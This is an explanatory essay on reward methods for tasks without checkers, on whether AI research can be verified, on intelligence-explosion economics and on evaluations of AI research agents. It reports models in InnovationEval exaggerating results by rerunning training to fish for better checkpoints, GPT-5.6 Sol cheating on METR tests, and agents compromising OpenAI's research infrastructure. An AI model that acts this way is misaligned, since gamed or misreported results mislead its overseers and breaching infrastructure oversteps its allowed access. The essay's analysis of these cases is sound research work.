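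Lee's comparison explains why practice is so easy to get in mathematics, but machines can also learn without a perfect simulation. In his hammering example, a robot hand that learned from human demonstrations as well as trial and error held the hammer much more naturally than one that learned by trial and error alone. Language models start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, including a lot about how people behave. The Remote Labor Index is evidence that they can improve quickly at work that has no exact simulator, but it leaves out conversations with clients, which Lee considers the hardest part of the job to simulate.

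### Training with written criteria

Developers can train a model on work that has no automatic checker by writing down what a good answer should contain. For a question about chest pain, the criteria might give 5 points for telling the patient to get emergency help, 3 for asking about other medicines and 2 for using plain language. Another AI model grades each answer against these criteria. An answer that meets the first and last gets 7 of the 10 points, which becomes a reward of 0.7, and training proceeds much as it does with a checker.

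Gunjal and colleagues tested this method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, their best model scored about 30% higher than models trained with an AI grader that gave each answer only an overall mark. HealthBench also uses written criteria and an AI grader, so part of the gain may come from learning what such graders mark highly. On difficult science questions with definite answers, the gain was about 7%.

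Developers can also combine the two kinds of training. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) trains a single model with exact checks where they exist and an AI judge for open-ended tasks such as creative writing. It orders the tasks by measuring how training on one affects performance on those already learned. The order matters because training on one task can make the model worse at another.

Another method needs no grader at all, only an example of a good answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* applies it to long answers, such as mathematical proofs, that a program can't simply compare with an answer key. The model writes some reasoning, c, about a question, q, and the reward depends on how likely a known good answer, a, becomes after that reasoning. The method relies on the inequality

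log p(a | q) ≥ average of log p(a | q, c)

where the average is over the reasoning the model might write. Training raises the right-hand side, which puts a higher floor under the probability of the good answer.

Gurung and Lapata used a similar idea for fiction in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025). They rewarded a model for plans that made the real next chapter of a book more likely. Readers preferred the trained model's chapters to the original model's about 65% of the time, which is roughly how often a chess player beats an opponent rated 100 points lower. The gain was moderate, and Gurung and Lapata didn't test whether the model also got better at anything else.

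These methods work best when experts can describe a good answer or have already written one, as in medicine, proofs and fiction. They help much less with a ten-year business strategy. Experts could write criteria for one, but the criteria would reflect what they currently believe makes a strategy good, so a model could lose marks for a better strategy that none of them had thought of.

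## Whether AI research itself can be checked like mathematics

In AI research, a gain in skill can help produce the next gain. If each AI system were much better than the last at building its successor, progress could accelerate into the intelligence explosion that Good described and Chollet thinks implausible. How likely this is depends partly on how much of AI research a machine can check as easily as it can check a proof.

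### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The return on cognitive reinvestment is what a system gains by using its intelligence to build more intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains the idea with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to k new ones. The reaction died away when k was below 1 and grew exponentially when k was above 1.

Suppose an improvement of 10 units makes possible another of 10k units, which makes possible one of 10k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is 10/(1 − k), which is 20 units for k = 0.5 and 100 for k = 0.9. If k is 1.1, the first 20 improvements add up to 573 units, and the total grows without limit.

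People who expect a k well below 1 argue that each further gain takes exponentially more searching, so a million von Neumanns would achieve only logarithmically more than one von Neumann. With k just above 1, progress would resemble the growth of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential for decades. Yudkowsky argues that k could be much higher, partly because an AI could use its discoveries to make itself larger or faster, which people have never been able to do with their own brains.

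These returns differ from the returns to skill in any one field. A system could surpass every number theorist and still have a k near zero, if number theory doesn't help anyone build better AI. A brilliant programmer also adds little to k if every new idea has to be tested in a slow experiment.

The length of each cycle also matters. The Chicago reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control only because 0.6% of them came out late. Without that delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. In AI, the delays come from training models and building chips, but in Yudkowsky's explosive scenario the system can improve itself a long way before it needs new chip factories.

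### From timing a program to making a model safe

AI research includes several kinds of work, and some are much easier to check than others:

| Work | How people judge the result | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | time it and compare its outputs with the old ones | usually low |
| Lowering training loss | train a model and measure the loss | from a few dollars to millions |
| Choosing research directions | see what comes of them | months or years of work |
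| Making models useful or safe | no agreed score | varies, and problems may appear only in use |

Speeding up code is the part of AI research that can be checked most like mathematics, and AlphaEvolve's improvements to Google's training software were of this kind. Another test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The best entries take less than two minutes, though contestants have to average many runs because the times vary.

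In July, METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, used the speedrun to compare agents with people. Two prolific contestants suggested that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. METR then estimated each agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which people start to achieve more than the agent for the same money. The horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough to pay people for a 1.2% speedup. The gains from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were real, but the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs.

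When an agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice doesn't double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. The agent quickly takes the apples within its reach, and a second run finds few that the first one missed. So a cheap checker doesn't guarantee high returns on reinvestment.

Training loss is also a number, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. But measuring it requires training a model. OpenRSI, a project building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists a pretraining task that takes 18,432 hours on an H100, a common AI chip. At $2 per chip-hour, one run would cost about $37,000. METR notes that for the largest models, researchers may not know how well a new training method works until they have spent millions of dollars on computing.

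Research directions have no such number. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers, and that automated judges agreed only weakly with their ratings. A model trained on those ratings did much better, coming close to the consistency of human reviewers. But the scientists favoured ideas similar to their own, so a system rewarded by such a judge might learn to favour them too. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and AI researchers might judge ideas differently.

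*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar divide in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

Usefulness and safety are even harder to score. A company can count how often a model helps with a dangerous request and how often it refuses a harmless one, but it has to decide how many harmless requests it will refuse to prevent one dangerous answer. Some failures also appear only in use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how, on 20 July, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Confirming one failure doesn't rule out others, as with security holes.

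### A gain that disappears at scale

Researchers save money by trying ideas on small models first, but a method that wins a small test can lose a large one. Let C be the amount of computing relative to the small test. Suppose the old method leaves an avoidable loss of C^(−0.10) and a new one leaves 0.9 × C^(−0.09). The new method starts ahead but improves more slowly:

| Computing, relative to the small test | Avoidable loss with the new method |
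|---|---|
| 1 | 10% lower |
| 10 | 8% lower |
| 1,000 | 4% lower |
| 1,000,000 | 3% higher |

The old method overtakes the new one at about 38,000 times the original amount of computing. A researcher who could run only the first two tests would see the new method's advantage shrink from 10% to 8%, and might easily attribute that to random variation between runs.

It may also be impossible to test some ideas on a small model. Reinforcement learning with a checker works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so a method for teaching very hard problems may help a strong model a great deal without helping a weak one at all.

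But many small results carry over. Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was first an entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, and companies and researchers have since adopted it widely.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an AI system can carry out a whole research project, from the first idea to a working method. In the first version, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They were asked to invent a post-training method, a way of improving a model after it has learned to predict text, that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

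Fable 5 made no real improvement. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but its method slowed training. At equal training time, and excluding gains from lucky reruns, Sol achieved 15% of that gain, and even this seems to have come from methods it had already learned.

Both models also exaggerated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which Fable 5's notes described as fishing for better checkpoints (saved versions of the model). If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though the method hasn't changed. Repetition doesn't help with Lean, which rejects the same wrong proof every time. Epoch's researchers had to examine the work by hand to find out what the models had achieved.

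GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out later and were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and abandoned it. Both still fell short of the original, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea, in addition to finding one.

Owen and Bye present these as early results and plan to test more inventions. One paper is a small sample, and SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a success that human researchers chose to publish. Most people given 3,000 GPU-hours might not match it either. Epoch didn't report a human attempt on the same budget, so the 15% figure measures only the share of SDPO's gain that was achieved, not ability relative to a human researcher.

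MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarizes a similar test by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original researchers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

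### Three agent workdays for every human one

AI companies have published more encouraging figures about their own research. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. If a day of agent time produced as much as a day of human work, AI would be doing about three quarters of the research.

They are almost certainly not worth the same. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company hasn't shown that 3.1 times the agent time produces 3.1 times the scientific output.

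OpenAI also says that people still set its priorities and decide which results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, but this could understate the agents' role in planning, because it takes only a sentence to recommend dropping a project.

OpenAI published newer figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now complete 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided. They succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model. METR counts more efficient inference among the improvements that should be easy to check. If those coding tasks were of that kind, AI can still do poorly at work that is easy to check.

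The amount of code is an even less reliable guide to progress. METR cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview led the company's staff to merge eight times as many lines of code. They estimated that they had become about four times as productive, and METR's own survey of AI users gave an estimate of about two times, though both reports urge caution about such estimates. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, her research would go only 1.8 times faster by Amdahl's formula. The extra code may also be less valuable than the code people would have written first.

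GPT-5.6 Sol has been better at carrying out AI research work than at advancing the field. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. In InnovationEval, Sol mostly failed to invent a better way of post-training.

In June, METR (2026) concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. METR had trouble measuring Sol's ability because Sol cheated on some of the tests. After excluding the attempts in which it cheated, METR estimated that Sol could handle tasks that take a person 71 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

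### When thinking is plentiful and chips are not

Even if AI could do all the thinking in AI research, it would still have to run experiments, and the number of chips can't grow as fast as the number of AIs doing the research. This is the main objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. Better-planned experiments would save some computing at first, but if ideas keep getting harder to find, each new one will need more experiments, and progress will slow again.

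*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from 2025, examines a mathematical version of the objection. The formula is the one Kording and Marinescu used for the whole economy, with thinking and computing as the two inputs. If computing stays fixed while thinking becomes unlimited, the most that progress can speed up is a factor of

α^(1/ρ)

where α is the percentage by which progress speeds up when computing rises by 1%, and ρ is a negative number that sets the strength of the bottleneck. With α = 0.5, the limits are:

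| ρ | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 |

Epoch AI had used ρ = −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that this is a poor guide. Such studies typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines, while an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or more. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter ones. Over longer periods ρ seems closer to zero, because companies reorganize to use whatever has become plentiful. Yudkowsky had made a related point about his reactor analogy, that an intelligent agent looks for a way around an obstacle, while uranium doesn't rearrange itself around a rod that absorbs its neutrons.

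The choice of α matters just as much. With ρ = −0.4, the greatest speedup is 1.7 if α is 0.8 but 56 if α is 0.2. A reader of the essay objected that α = 0.5 assumes thinking and computing are equally scarce today, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The reader also imagined an AI company whose only computer is a man with an abacus. The formula implies that modern chips could make its research only a few times faster, which is absurd. So the formula can't be reliable over such large changes, and the low ceilings it gives shouldn't be trusted much.

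A more practical reply is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If a better algorithm halves the cost of training a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level of ability. Sceptics answer that the important experiments are those close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. But the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past decade, and according to the essay, there is no sign that algorithmic progress slowed as a result.

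AI may also choose experiments better than human experts do. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. A separate AI agent wrote the code, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the scores. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

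That is the best evidence so far that thinking can replace some computing, but it has limits. The models' progress had not sped up when measured by final score instead of efficiency. Sherburn also supplied the problems, so the test did not measure how well the models choose what to work on. Each attempt was limited to 40 H100-hours, while a single run of OpenRSI's pretraining task uses 460 times as much.

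Some improvements, such as better software around a finished model, better training data and cheaper inference, need few large experiments. A software explosion would need only one of these to keep producing gains for long enough. The essay puts the chance of such an explosion at 10–40%, defining it as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) within a year, without more hardware. This is a personal guess, but the range seems reasonable given how little anyone knows about ρ.

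### Evidence that would favour each side

The most useful test would be to increase the number of AI agents while keeping computing fixed. OpenAI's published figures can't provide this, because both rose together in 2026. The two sides also expect different results elsewhere:

| Observation | If computing is a tight limit | If thinking can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| More agents on the same chips | progress hardly speeds up | progress keeps speeding up |
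| Gains found in small experiments | many disappear in large models | most carry over |
| Companies with equally good agents | those with more chips pull ahead | those with fewer chips keep up |
| Computing gets cheaper relative to staff | its share of research budgets falls | its share holds steady or rises |

In August, OpenAI introduced security restrictions that limited where researchers could run its Astra models. Over the next week, those models' share of the chips fell sharply, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. This is a small piece of evidence for the sceptics' view, because OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips. Nobody has reported whether those experiments were worth as much as the ones they replaced.

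Better scores on InnovationEval would support the other side, especially if the models matched several new papers they had never seen. The evidence would be stronger still if the methods also worked in much larger models. On METR's speedrun, the equivalent would be an agent that kept beating people however much money both spent, and so had no expenditure horizon.
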